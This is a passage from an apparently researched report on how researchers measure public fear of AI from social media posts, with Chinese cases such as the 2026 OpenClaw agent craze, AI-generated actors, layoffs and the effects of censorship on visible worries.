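Reading millions of posts is impractical, so many researchers use software that counts how many words in each post appear on a list for an emotion such as fear or anger. A well-known English list is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count). *How Do Chinese People View Cyberbullying?*, a study of Weibo posts, used a Chinese version that follows LIWC's categories and adds common Weibo words. The added words matter because a direct translation leaves out local slang, such as *juan* (literally "rolling up"), which young Chinese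 people use for exhausting competition. Other studies start with a list made in China, as the Weibo study *Understanding Public Perceptions of Lung Cancer in China* did.

Even a good word list ignores how people use the words. The Chinese word *kongpa* is made of two characters that mean fear, but people mostly use it like "I'm afraid" in "I'm afraid AI can't do that yet", so a list can count fear where there is none. It can also miss fear expressed through irony. If a laid-off programmer writes "Thank you, AI, now I can finally sleep in", a list would probably count the post as grateful. The cyberbullying study also deleted emojis and Latin letters before its analysis. Doing this to posts about AI would remove many signs of irony, along with the names "AI" and "ChatGPT".

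People are not very good at identifying the emotions in other people's posts either. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 American social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, then had strangers and language models label the same posts. For individual emotions, agreement between the writers and the outsiders ranged from 0 to 0.45 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Strangers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer did somewhat better than other strangers. All the participants lived in one country, and outsiders may well do worse with posts from another culture. When a study reports that 10% of posts express fear, the safest interpretation is that a reader saw fear in 10% of them.

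### Checking language models against human coders

Researchers increasingly use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to label posts. These models can handle slang and context that a word list ignores, but most tests of their accuracy use English. For *BRIGHTER*, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) assembled nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages, including Weibo posts, and fluent speakers labelled the emotions in them. The language models they tested struggled even in English and German, and did worse in languages with little training data, many of them African. Newer models may do better, but a researcher studying Nigerian posts in Yoruba or Hausa can't assume that a model that scores well in English will also do well in those languages.

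Later results for larger languages are more encouraging. In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (2026), three people labelled 2,700 posts in English, Spanish, Japanese and Turkish as positive or negative about the market. Agreement between OpenAI's GPT-5 and the majority of the three was 0.80, while agreement between pairs of humans was 0.67 to 0.71. This comparison slightly favours the model, because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes and is therefore easier to match than a single person's labels. The task was also easier than finding fear of AI rule, since there were only two labels and each applied to half of the posts.

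*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2025) used the combined votes of three automatic classifiers to label Chinese sentences, and the labels matched those of native speakers on 83.5% of 200 sentences. Those sentences came from language models, which tend to write more plainly than angry or joking Weibo users.

Labelling posts in English translation can lose some of their meaning, and native speakers can check for this by reading the originals. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to factual errors, the lead annotator labelled English translations, and native speakers then corrected the labels against the original text. They disagreed with some of the labels, and some categories did not fit another language well. The same could happen with fear, because a translator has to decide whether a phrase like *kongpa* means dread or just "probably".

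### Grouping posts by topic

To find out what thousands of posts are about, researchers commonly use a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) introduced to machine learning. It treats each post as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. A topic about jobs, for example, would give high probabilities to "salary" and "boss".

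The model assumes that someone writes a post by repeating two steps for every word: they pick a topic according to the post's mixture, and then pick a word according to that topic's probabilities. Nobody writes like this, but the assumption lets software work backwards from the words to the topics that would make those posts most likely. The basic formula is:

P(word in post) = sum over all topics of [P(topic in post) × P(word in topic)]

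Suppose a post is 70% about jobs and 30% about hospitals, and that "doctor" has a probability of 0.01 in the jobs topic and 0.05 in the hospitals topic. The probability that any given word in the post is "doctor" is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.022.

This formula doesn't use word order, so the model represents "AI will replace doctors" and "doctors will replace AI" identically. Chinese poses a further problem because it has no spaces between words, so software has to split the text first. If it splits the term for artificial intelligence in two, one half is *rengong*, which can mean "artificial" but also "done by a person", as in a request to speak to a human agent.

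Researchers also have to choose the number of topics, since Blei and colleagues' basic model assumes it is already known. They commonly use perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts posts it has not seen, and coherence, which measures how well a topic's top words belong together. The two measures can lead to different numbers. In *China public emotion analysis under normalization of COVID-19 epidemic*, perplexity allowed up to 12 topics among Weibo posts that expressed fear, while coherence was highest at 5. Jiang and colleagues used both measures and chose 8 topics for medical AI. *Examining Public Concerns and Attitudes toward Unfair Events Involving Elderly Travelers* started with 26, a number chosen through intuition and manual checks, and then merged several topics by hand. The lung cancer study used 50.

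*Determination of the Number of Topics Intrinsically* (2024) concluded that the best number of topics depends less on the texts than on the model, the method for choosing the number, and the purpose of the analysis. Collecting more posts would therefore not settle which number to use. The choice could determine whether fear of AI rule appears in the findings. With 8 topics, a few hundred posts about machines taking over would probably be grouped into a broad topic about society, while with 50 they might get their own topic.

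The software produces only lists of words, and a person has to name the topic of each list. Jiang and colleagues chose the name "societal benefits and risk challenges" for a topic whose top words were society, capability, work, education, learning, impact, privacy, risk, ethics and challenges. Someone interested in employment could just as fairly have named it "worries about work and retraining", and a newspaper could then have reported that Chinese people worry about their jobs.

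In *Objectifying the Subjective*, Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people to name topics from each topic's 25 most probable words and explain how they did it. People tended to start with a few striking words and then adjust the name to fit the others. Reading typical posts first reduces the risk of basing the name on a few striking words. In the lung cancer study, two authors read typical posts, named the topics separately and then settled their differences.

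Researchers can read a comment carefully and still disagree about what it means. In Jiang and colleagues' study, two coders read a comment saying that AI sometimes gets things subtly wrong and that people must be able to notice. One coded it as a weakness of AI and the other as a skill that people need. They agreed to keep both codes, but either coder working alone would have described the public's views differently.

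### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

A classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories, can make a rare fear seem more common than it is. Suppose 500 of 10,000 posts express fear of AI rule. If the classifier finds 80% of these (400) and wrongly flags 5% of the rest (475), the researcher will count 875 fearful posts instead of 500.

| | Express the fear | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
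| Flagged | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 875 posts, or 8.75%, but 475 of them, more than half, do not express the fear. A researcher who reported the flagged share would overstate how common the fear is by three quarters.

The researcher can recover the true share if the error rates are known:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

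Here the true positive rate is the 80% of fearful posts that the classifier finds, and the false positive rate is the 5% of other posts that it wrongly flags. The corrected share of fearful posts is (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05, or 5%. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Quantification* (2019) describes this correction for sentiment in different languages. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), adjusting for a language model's errors lowered the estimated share of British police logs with signs of mental ill health from 29.4% to 22.9%.

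To use the formula, researchers need good estimates of the error rates, which they get from posts that people have labelled by hand. If they checked only 200 posts without the fear and found 10 wrong flags, the false positive rate could plausibly be anything from about 2% to 8%. The corrected share could then be anything from about 9% down to 1%, even if the other numbers were exact. Researchers must also check some unflagged posts, because they can't tell from flagged posts alone how many fearful posts the classifier missed.

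This problem gets worse as the fear gets rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 posts expressed fear of AI rule, the same classifier would find 8 of them and wrongly flag about 500 others. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, warns that when only about one report in a thousand describes what is being counted, a corrected count becomes meaningless unless the classifier makes almost no false positives.

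The correction also assumes that error rates stay the same throughout the collection, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) notes about its own use of the formula. This is doubtful when the posts come from several countries. Suppose 5% of posts in each of two countries express the fear, and the classifier catches 80% of them in both languages. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other posts in one language and 10% in the other, it will flag 8.75% of all posts in the first country and 13.5% in the second. A careless researcher would mistake that gap for a cultural difference.

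### People who do not post

Even a perfect classifier would measure only the fears that people post. In the 2017 study, among users who disclosed their gender, 73% of those who posted about medical AI were men, compared with 38% of the full collection. Among users who disclosed their age, 52% of those who posted about medical AI were over 30, compared with 16% of the full collection. So the people who discussed medical AI differed from other Weibo users, who are themselves younger and more educated than the Chinese population.

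If one in ten adults in a country posts about AI, and 5% of those who post express fear of AI rule, the people expressing this fear make up 0.5% of all adults. Even if everyone who posts writes exactly what they feel, the posts contain no information about the other 90% of adults, so the share of adults with this fear could be anywhere from 0.5% to 90.5%. Collecting more posts from the same people would not narrow this range. Researchers can give more weight to posts from under-represented groups, such as women, but this assumes that women who post about AI have the same fears as women who don't, and checking that would require asking women who don't post.

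## China: how new products and layoffs set off fear of being replaced

In early 2026, two products made the fear of being replaced by AI a leading subject of online discussion in China. They were OpenClaw, a program that people queued to get, and a pair of AI-generated actors. Chinese users had already been posting about AI and unemployment for years, so the products spread an existing fear.

### Posts about AI and unemployment before 2026

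In late June 2024, a taxi company in Wuhan published a letter about its drivers' falling income, in which it accused technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, an idiom for taking away someone's livelihood. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, notes that the letter focused more on ride-hailing apps, but people online seized on the parts about the driverless taxis that Baidu was introducing in the city. A couple of weeks later, one of the driverless taxis hit a pedestrian, and the argument about rice bowls became a top trending topic.

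Semafor reports that Wuhan's taxi drivers also paralysed the driverless service by repeatedly hailing cars and then cancelling. Sheehan heard the same story but found no trace of it online. He thinks it may have been a rumour, or censors may have removed the evidence. The letter and the online argument are much better documented.

*How Does the Impact of AI Cause Occupational Anxiety?* (*AI冲击何以引发职业焦虑?*) examines what Weibo users wrote about AI and unemployment between 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 31 December 2024. The researchers used sentiment analysis to label the tone of the posts and LDA, the topic model described earlier, to sort them by subject. They also used semantic network analysis, which maps the words that people use together. For example, the map would link "programmer" and "layoff" if they often appeared in the same posts.

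The researchers found three kinds of perceived risk. Some posts expressed concern that an individual's abilities might no longer be good enough, which is close to the fear of becoming obsolete. Others expressed replacement fear, the concern that AI might replace a whole occupational group. Posts about society expressed a fear of mass unemployment, which people can have even if they feel safe in their own jobs.

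The posts were mostly negative, but posts about unemployment usually are, so they are little evidence of how Weibo users see AI. Gao and colleagues found few negative posts about medical AI from 2017. The two studies collected posts on different subjects, so comparing them can't show whether Weibo users turned against AI in the years between.

The Weibo researchers also thought that conflicts over the distribution of power lay behind the posts. In the Wuhan letter, for example, the taxi company accused technology companies of "monopolizing resources", a complaint about who gains from the machines as well as what the machines can do. The researchers also found that news and emotion spread at the same time, and concluded that this helped to polarise opinion. Their findings suggest that a popular new product would bring a burst of emotional posts, as happened just over a year after their data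 ended.

### The rush to install OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks itself instead of only answering questions. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. It runs on the user's computer, connects to a language model such as ChatGPT, and can reply to emails, manage a calendar or book a hotel. Chinese users nicknamed it "lobster" or "crayfish" after its logo and called using it "raising a lobster". According to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026), China's large cloud companies rushed to make their own versions after Steinberger joined OpenAI in mid-February 2026.

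Training courses appeared within days. Huang Yanyan, who had moved from the property business into AI, first came across OpenClaw on 1 February, and her company in Xiamen began teaching it on 26 February, as people returned to work after the Lunar New Year. She expected 30 people at an informal talk on 5 March, and 200 came, including parents with their children. She told the local newspaper 海峡导报 (*突然爆火的AI“龙虾”*, 2026) that people used to queue outside sales offices to buy flats and now queued outside companies to ask about OpenClaw.

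The best-known queue was outside Tencent's building in Shenzhen, where a stall offered free installation. Nancy, a writer for the news site PANews, wrote that around a thousand people queued, including schoolchildren and old people. By 8 March, "raising crayfish" was one of the most discussed subjects on Weibo. That day, the state news agency Xinhua published an introduction to OpenClaw that warned of its risks, according to Global Times' *China's state news media issues security warning over OpenClaw* (2026).

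The technology companies had commercial reasons to encourage the rush. An agent uses many tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. Fortune (2026) reported that agents also gave some large companies a chance to catch up with their rivals. Tencent's chatbot had 109 million users at the time, while ByteDance's had 315 million. Fewer people might have queued if a company that wanted more users had not offered them free help.

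Some people found OpenClaw useful. Frank Gao, an entrepreneur interviewed for AFP's *AI agent 'Lobster Fever' grips China despite risks* (2026), had spent long hours managing his social media accounts before he handed the work to the agent. Others found that they had to pay for every task and spend a lot of time correcting mistakes. The technology blogger Yuan Guoxing wrote on Weibo, in rough translation, "Install it and you fear the upkeep; don't, and you fear falling behind." He said that serious work could cost tens or even hundreds of yuan a day.

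Yuan's line clearly expresses the fear of becoming obsolete, but other popular posts made fun of that fear. Fan Deng, a widely followed Weibo user, advised people to look after themselves before raising a lobster. Sixth Tone's *The Enthusiasm and Anxiety Behind China’s OpenClaw Craze* describes a collage captioned "The hat has changed, but the people haven't." It shows people in OpenClaw hats below an old photograph of people with aluminium pots on their heads, who believed the pots would help them receive cosmic energy.

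Within a month, many users had given up on the agent. Some beginners paid to have it removed, and The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment* reported that a backlash from "lobster victims" had prompted regulators to act.

### The peak in searches for "AI anxiety"

Searches for "AI anxiety" on WeChat rose about the same time as interest in OpenClaw. StratNews Global reported that the searches climbed steeply from mid-February and peaked at over 2 million on 10 March, two days after OpenClaw became one of the main subjects on Weibo. The phrase also trended on Weibo around the same time.

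The 2 million figure is a score from WeChat Index, Tencent's tool for tracking interest in a term, not the number of people who searched for the phrase. Tony Peng, a former AI reporter who follows Chinese technology, was probably the first to publish it. StratNews Global drew on his account, and Sheehan credits him with an article on the growth of "AI anxiety".

The peak is good evidence that the phrase suddenly became popular, but weaker evidence that people became more afraid. Podcasts, articles and videos were all using it, and some people probably searched for it to find out what everyone was talking about. The phrase also covers several fears. One blogger wrote that he had spent the Lunar New Year with intense "AI anxiety", but he described pressure to keep up with new tools rather than expecting to lose his job.

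Searches for "AI anxiety" rose as the OpenClaw agent became popular, so the timing leaves open whether fear caused the rush to install it or the rush caused the fear. If people had installed it because they were already afraid, searches might have been high beforehand. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst in Beijing whom Sheehan quotes, wrote that Chinese media and video platforms kept repeating that learning an AI tool would lead to a well-paid job. Someone who hears this every day could easily become afraid of not learning it.

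### AI actors and the fear of being replaced

On 18 March, eight days after the peak, the production company Yaoke Media announced that it had signed two AI-generated actors, Qin Lingyue and Lin Xiyan, and would release a series starring them. It also opened social media accounts to show their "daily life". According to NetEase's *AI演员撞脸多位明星*, the subject trended online, and many users said they did not want to watch AI actors.

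The dispute combined two complaints. The first was that the AI actors' faces closely resembled those of real stars, which raised the question of whether Yaoke had violated the stars' rights. OECD's *AI-Generated Actors Spark Portrait Rights Controversy in China* (2026) treats this as the main issue. The second was that AI would take actors' work, especially in supporting roles. StratNews Global reported that a hashtag saying Yaoke would not replace supporting actors with AI soon began to trend as the company tried to calm people down. Counting all posts about the AI actors would therefore overstate how many people were worried about jobs.

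Online opinion had been less sympathetic to film extras a few days earlier. OECD's *Controversy Over Proposed AI Replacement of Crowd Actors in China* (2026) reports that the entertainer Huang An warned that replacing extras with AI would lead to job losses and damage the training of new talent. Many users supported the technology even though it might harm these workers. The OECD's summary was written by an AI and gives no numbers, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that people who fear being replaced don't always object when others are.

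Film workers had reason to worry. The Standard's *Short AI films shake up micro drama industry* reported that AI-generated film cost about a tenth as much as live action and that more than two million people depended on micro-dramas, series with very short episodes that people watch on their phones. The photographer Fan Xiang had found only one job that March. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reported that about 50,000 new AI-generated micro-dramas appeared that month on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

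People in the industry differed over what to do. 许 and 徐 (2026), writing in the newspaper China Film News on 1 April, wanted "anxiety" about AI actors to drive the industry's development. In March, several well-known voice actors had publicly protested against companies that used their voices for AI without permission, ChinaTalk reported.

Another argument began on 20 April, when the streaming platform iQIYI presented a database where actors can authorise digital doubles of themselves. More than 100 performers had agreed to join. Jiang (2026), in *AI database to create actors' digital doubles fuels online debate*, reported that people again asked whether AI would replace actors, although this time the actors had consented. Consent removes the complaint about using actors' faces without permission, but supporting actors could still lose roles to other people's doubles.

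### Layoffs after the craze

By September the OpenClaw craze was over. Semafor's *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (2026) quotes a Chinese technology outlet that called OpenClaw a "relic of the past", mainly because it was hard to set up and expensive to run. By then, more copies were running in the United States than in China.

The fear of losing work lasted longer, partly because layoffs continued. Kiến Thức's *AI khiến nhân viên văn phòng Trung Quốc gánh việc*, a Vietnamese report, describes Wu Qiong, a data analyst assigned to automate repetitive reports with AI. In April 2026 her employer dissolved her 50-person department, and she took a job in manufacturing for about 30% less pay. In June a Beijing internet company dismissed the programmer Cang Shu and half of his team. He told Bloomberg that this time was different because AI had caused the reorganisation.

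Former employees can't always know why a company cut jobs, and a company may prefer to blame AI rather than poor sales. For a broader view, Bloomberg analysed about 10 million job advertisements from July 2021 to June 2025 for a report in November 2026. According to The Insider's *В Китае с 2021 года число вакансий в профессиях, уязвимых для ИИ*, advertisements for the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 10 percentage points more than the rest. This extra fall was small compared with the overall one, as the total number of advertisements halved, partly because the economy had slowed.

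Estimates of AI's own effect vary widely. One study cited by The Insider found that AI had reduced hiring by 5.2% between 2023 and early 2026, while another put the loss of vacancies at 21%. Prime's *Волны увольнений* (2026) reports that the lower estimate comes from Chen Qin, who analysed 116 million advertisements and found the greatest losses in jobs asking for one to three years of experience. Many people in their twenties would be moving into these jobs.

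Bloomberg's economists estimate that AI could displace about 70 million workers in China and about 45 million in the United States. The risk per person is much lower in China, which has roughly four times as many people. This fits ChinaTalk's estimate that most Chinese workers do physical jobs. The fear is likely to be strongest among young people with degrees, who are also among the most likely to write about it online.

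Some of the advertisements also give people reason to fear becoming obsolete. The recruitment site Zhaopin found that in the first quarter of 2026 employers wanted 29% fewer editors and 21% fewer graphic designers than a year earlier, but 73% more people with skills in large language models. A designer who reads these figures could reasonably conclude that she should retrain. But the percentages don't give the number of jobs in each group, so she can't tell from them whether there will be enough new jobs for everyone who retrains.

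Laoganma, a famous chilli sauce brand, drew anger in October after it promoted its use of AI by announcing that it had cut its workforce by 90%. Users asked whether robots would be eating the sauce and threatened to make its products disappear from the shelves. 최, a Korean correspondent in Beijing, reports this in the column *현대인의 편치않은 동반자, AI 혁명의 그늘* and also describes an AI-generated rap video in which the poet Du Fu and other historical figures lament failed job searches, harsh competition and the fear of dismissal. The video passed 100 million views soon after its release, which suggests that many people enjoy watching AI-generated videos while sharing the worries in them.

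On 23 October China's cabinet, the State Council, told local governments to be careful about how fast they introduce AI in industries that employ many people. According to Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, officials had not called for a slowdown this clearly before.

### The "last bus" argument

Many people in China worry about AI, yet many also welcome it in surveys and queue for it. *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, an essay by Qian (2026) for Asterisk, argues that this enthusiasm is partly fear. In her account, the state-sector layoffs of the 1990s taught people that nobody can stop economic change and that those who fail to adapt are on their own. This lesson then spread through the whole society. She argues that people now rush to adopt AI so as not to be left behind, and that pollsters record the rush as optimism.

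By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers in China's state sector had lost their jobs. State enterprises used to provide housing, medical care, childcare and pensions as well as wages, so losing a job meant losing most of these too. The layoffs were concentrated in the north-east, where nearly 1,700 people a day lost their jobs in Liaoning province alone. Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold in ten years.

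Workers had good reason to feel abandoned. The state opened re-employment centres in 1998 and introduced a minimum income for city residents in 1999, but the payments were often too small or never arrived. In one case an official embezzled the subsidies of 556 laid-off workers. Qian also quotes a state newspaper that wrote in 2019, "when the era discards you, it will not even say goodbye."

There is less evidence that people learned to blame themselves. For this, Qian relies on villagers in Liaoning who told the anthropologist Xiang Biao that they looked down on neighbours who had failed to find work abroad. They were talking about migration, not factory layoffs. Qian also quotes a laid-off miner who had trusted his enterprise and felt it had taken advantage of him. He blamed his employer, as the users who threatened Laoganma later did.

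Qian's argument is weakest where it connects the 1990s to the present, because it cites no study linking memories of the layoffs to the use of AI today. A good test would compare people whose parents lost state jobs with people of the same age and education whose parents kept theirs. If those memories affect AI use, the first group should be quicker to pay for AI courses or install a new agent.

The places where people queued do little to support Qian's argument. Shenzhen is in the Pearl River Delta, which did very well out of the reforms. But the queue outside Tencent's building there is a poor test of regional memory, because the company is based in the city and many residents come from other provinces. Qian believes that the "last bus" mentality long ago spread beyond the north-east to all classes. That may be true, but it makes her argument harder to test, because it leaves no group without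 the mentality for comparison.

She supports the argument with earlier rushes to learn new skills. People crowded into stadiums to shout English phrases around the turn of the century, and millions learned to code in the late 2010s. But schools and the university entrance exam required English, and technology companies paid programmers far more than other employers did, so people could have joined these rushes without any memory of mass layoffs. Qian also mentions that Americans, who didn't live through China's layoffs, sell AI classes and try every new AI product.

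### Could the enthusiasm be real?

People who lived through the same decades might instead expect AI to improve their lives. China's GDP per person grew 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, and Sheehan points out that most people's jobs and living standards improved as technology changed. Wang Hanyang, a writer who spoke to ChinaTalk over broadband from a remote part of Yunnan province, said that Chinese people "truly believe" that technology is good.

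Some uses of AI have little to do with careers. Sixth Tone describes a 63-year-old grandmother in Lanzhou who chats with an AI assistant every day, asking about her phone and her grandson's eating habits to avoid bothering her son. The retired people in the OpenClaw queues had no job to lose either. Qian would probably reply that they could still fear exclusion, because people who didn't adopt mobile payments couldn't pay in most shops. That fear is plausible for payments, but people didn't need OpenClaw to shop.

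Qian accepts that some of the enthusiasm is real, particularly among those who benefited from the reforms, so the disagreement is about how much. In a 2025 survey cited by Sixth Tone, 50.2% of respondents were very excited about AI, 46.3% were both excited and worried, and 3.5% were only worried. The large mixed group fits her view that one person can feel both. But about half chose excitement without worry, which is hard to explain if fear is the main reason for the enthusiasm. They may have hidden their worries or not noticed them, but if both worry and its absence count as signs of fear, the argument can't be disproved.

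### Fear of becoming obsolete as the explanation

Several observers attribute the OpenClaw rush to fear without referring to the 1990s. Zhao called it "closer to grassroots career panic" than to grassroots adoption of technology, and Rui Ma thinks a fear of becoming obsolete drives the general rush to keep up with AI. Selena Guo, who researches technology and society at the advisory firm China Policy, told ChinaTalk that people think if they don't learn to use OpenClaw, an employer will hire someone else who knows how. Chen Hao, a humanities student who works in his university's career office, told Sixth Tone that people who can't keep up fear being excluded "before they even begin".

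This explanation requires only a difficult job market and the belief that AI skills help people compete in it, and both existed in early 2026. According to Semafor, this is the first time in living memory that a new technology has caused apprehension in China. If that is right, a lesson from the 1990s can't be the whole cause, because it should have made people just as anxious about earlier technologies. Qian could answer that people were anxious then too, and that observers mistook their anxiety for enthusiasm.

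Tencent's research institute surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese internet users in September 2025 and found that younger respondents reported more anxiety about their occupations. The youngest adults were born after the worst of the layoffs, which people now in their fifties lived through as workers. A shortage of jobs for graduates explains the pattern more directly than fears their parents may have passed on.

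Fear of becoming obsolete doesn't explain every eager user. Chinese civil servants have some of the safest jobs in the country, yet one person told ChinaTalk that those hoping for promotion seemed particularly enthusiastic about AI. A former organiser in the Communist Youth League said that by the end of 2025 their team was using the chatbot DeepSeek to write more than 80% of its speeches and summaries. These officials may just have wanted to finish dull paperwork faster.

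Most of the evidence that fear drove people to OpenClaw comes from analysts' judgements and a few interviews. Researchers could have asked people in the queues whether they were worried about their jobs and whether they would still have come if no employer cared about AI skills. The end of the craze doesn't show whether fear drove it, because frightened and enthusiastic users alike would abandon a program that was expensive and deleted their files.

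## How censorship, official messages and platforms shape the fear visible in China

Outside observers may never see a worry about AI in China because people decide not to post it, censors delete it, or the platform shows it to very few users. State media also influence how people discuss AI. Fear of losing work is still fairly visible, as the posts about OpenClaw and the layoffs show. Fears about crashes, surveillance or an AI catastrophe are harder to find, and it isn't obvious why.

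### Deleted posts and people who stop posting

On 26 April 2024, an Aito M7 Plus, an electric car with an assisted driving system, crashed on a highway in Shanxi province and burned. A woman who said that her husband, brother and son had died posted videos asking for an investigation. According to The Star's *How safe are driverless cars in China?* (2024), all her posts soon vanished, and she said she would not discuss the crash further. A business news outlet's long investigation into the safety of assisted driving also disappeared after it was published. National state media ignored the crash for nine days, then published the carmaker's statement denying responsibility.

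This case shows how hard it is to separate deletion from self-censorship. Someone may have put pressure on the woman, or she may have seen no point in posting again. Other people who heard what happened to her posts may have decided not to share their own doubts about self-driving cars, and there is no way to count the posts they didn't write.

People who criticise surveillance in China can face reprisals beyond having their posts deleted. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later warned about big data surveillance and a national digital identity system. Wang (2026) recounts in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that the authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended her account, and that state media attacked her. Wang, a human rights researcher, believes such reprisals have made this kind of criticism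 rare.

Posting pessimistic views in China can also be risky. A New York Times headline, *China Punishes ‘Excessively Pessimistic’ Social Media Users* (October 2025), described penalties that were not specific to AI, but they give a graduate a reason to hesitate before posting that machines have left young people without a future.

Censors have also removed articles about AI policy. Wang mentions articles in which writers urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. None of these writers predicted a catastrophe. Asking for foreign tools implicitly criticizes the government's internet controls, and that criticism may bother censors more than the writer's views on AI.

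Software now does much of the censoring that human reviewers used to do. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a WeChat message that never reached the sender's colleague. Another user tested the same phrase and confirmed that WeChat had censored it automatically. People whose messages vanish like this may conclude that nobody was interested in what they wrote.

China censors news of crashes involving automated driving unevenly. In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 that had been in assisted driving mode hit a concrete barrier in Anhui province, killing three university students. Censors had suppressed news of earlier accidents, but news of this one spread quickly, according to The Star's *China delays plans for mass production of self-driving cars after accident* (2025). Space Daily reported that an account identified as belonging to the driver's mother asked on Weibo why the car had caught fire. In December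 2025 a robotaxi hit people in Hunan province, and a video of residents and police trying to lift the car off an injured person circulated online, according to Caixin's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025).

### Hashtags and ranking

A hashtag can make one fear very visible and leave others out. During the argument about Baidu's driverless taxis in July 2024, one of the top hashtags in social media searches was "Are driverless cars stealing taxi drivers' livelihoods?", according to Khaleej Times' *China's drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace and passengers*. The state newspaper China Daily asked almost the same question in its coverage. People who answered the question wrote about jobs and fares, and a worry about machines making decisions for people would have been off topic.

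During the OpenClaw craze, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily argued that "technological anxiety" must be controllable, just as AI must be. Sheehan reports that it told platforms to stop playing up claims that people who don't use AI will be left behind.

It is unclear whether the platforms complied. If they did, posts about being left behind would have become less visible even if people were as worried as before, and a researcher counting popular posts could wrongly conclude that the fear had eased. The request may have had a legitimate purpose, since companies had used this fear to sell courses. But it makes trends in Chinese posts hard to interpret without knowing what each platform was promoting at the time.

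### How state media present the worry

State media rarely deny that people worry about AI and work. In a China Daily opinion article, *Labor pains and AI gains not the only option*, Liu (2026) writes that a popular software project called "colleague skill" triggered intense fears of replacement among workers. The project lets users feed a colleague's chat logs and documents into an AI agent, which then imitates the colleague's professional skills.

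The usual message is that the worry is manageable. Sheehan describes a March 2026 People's Daily commentary arguing that AI is not stealing people's rice bowls and presenting education and lifelong learning as a safety net. He points out that none of the measures it listed would redistribute money. The Shanghai news site SHINE mentioned critics' concerns about driverless taxis and job losses, but asserted that overall sentiment leaned towards optimism. It quoted a Wuhan resident who was pleased to have paid 7.2 yuan for a 15-kilometre ride, which is poor evidence of how taxi drivers feel.

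Some commentators have compared the drivers' worries with those of the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. Tan Yinliang, a professor at the China Europe International Business School, did so in an article for the school, not in state media. The comparison can make drivers look backward, because readers know that industrialisation eventually made people richer. But Tan took the drivers' problem seriously, noting that a ten-kilometre robotaxi ride cost 4 to 16 yuan, too little for a taxi driver to cover daily costs, and that China already had more than seven million licensed ride-hailing drivers.

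Scholars can also say openly that the government has its priorities wrong. The Tsinghua sociologist Sun Liping argued in 2024 that creating jobs should come before technological progress, according to China Policy's *social science scholars against robotaxi over unemployment*. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* found that Chinese academics, engineers and media commentators increasingly question whether AI will solve the country's economic problems. This fits Wang's view that people can raise concerns about job losses and scams in public, especially when they present them as part of responsible governance.

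It is difficult to tell how much state media change what people believe. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2019 survey in China by Cui and Wu. People who used more media tended to see more benefits in AI, but media use had no clear link to seeing risks. Favourable coverage could explain this, but it could also be that people who like technology read more about it.

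Chinese newspapers seem to have long been reassuring about AI. In another study that Brauner and colleagues summarise, Curran, Sun and Hong compared 27 Chinese and 30 American newspaper articles about the Go program AlphaGo and its 2016 match against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. The Chinese articles more often portrayed AlphaGo as non-threatening. With so few articles, chance could produce a gap of around 25 percentage points between the countries. The match took place more than six years before ChatGPT, so the comparison is useful mainly as history.

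### Institutions and ordinary users on Weibo

In *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, Zhang (2025) compared these official messages with what other people post. The study covers 20,037 Weibo posts about AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Zhang grouped the posts by topic with LDA and identified emotions with an expanded version of the NRC word list.

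Institutions mainly promoted compliance with rules. Ordinary users expressed eight emotions, particularly satire, outrage and anxiety, while arguing about misinformation, plagiarism and who counts as the author of a creative work. Zhang may have undercounted satire, because word lists often miss irony.

Zhang reports that Weibo posts raising existential questions or questions of justice received up to 7.3 times as much engagement as posts in line with official policy. "Gold V" accounts, which belong to widely read individuals, averaged 117.95 likes per post, and "Blue V" accounts, which belong to organisations, averaged 16.09. That ratio is also 7.3. The engagement figure may therefore mostly reflect a preference for posts by popular individuals, rather than a strong desire to discuss AI catastrophe among users who rarely get the chance.

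This figure is also a problematic measure of fear because it combines existential worries with worries about justice, and a user angry about a company copying artists' work is not necessarily afraid for humanity. Zhang's results show that emotional posts about AI were popular on Weibo, but not how many of them were about machines taking over or killing people.

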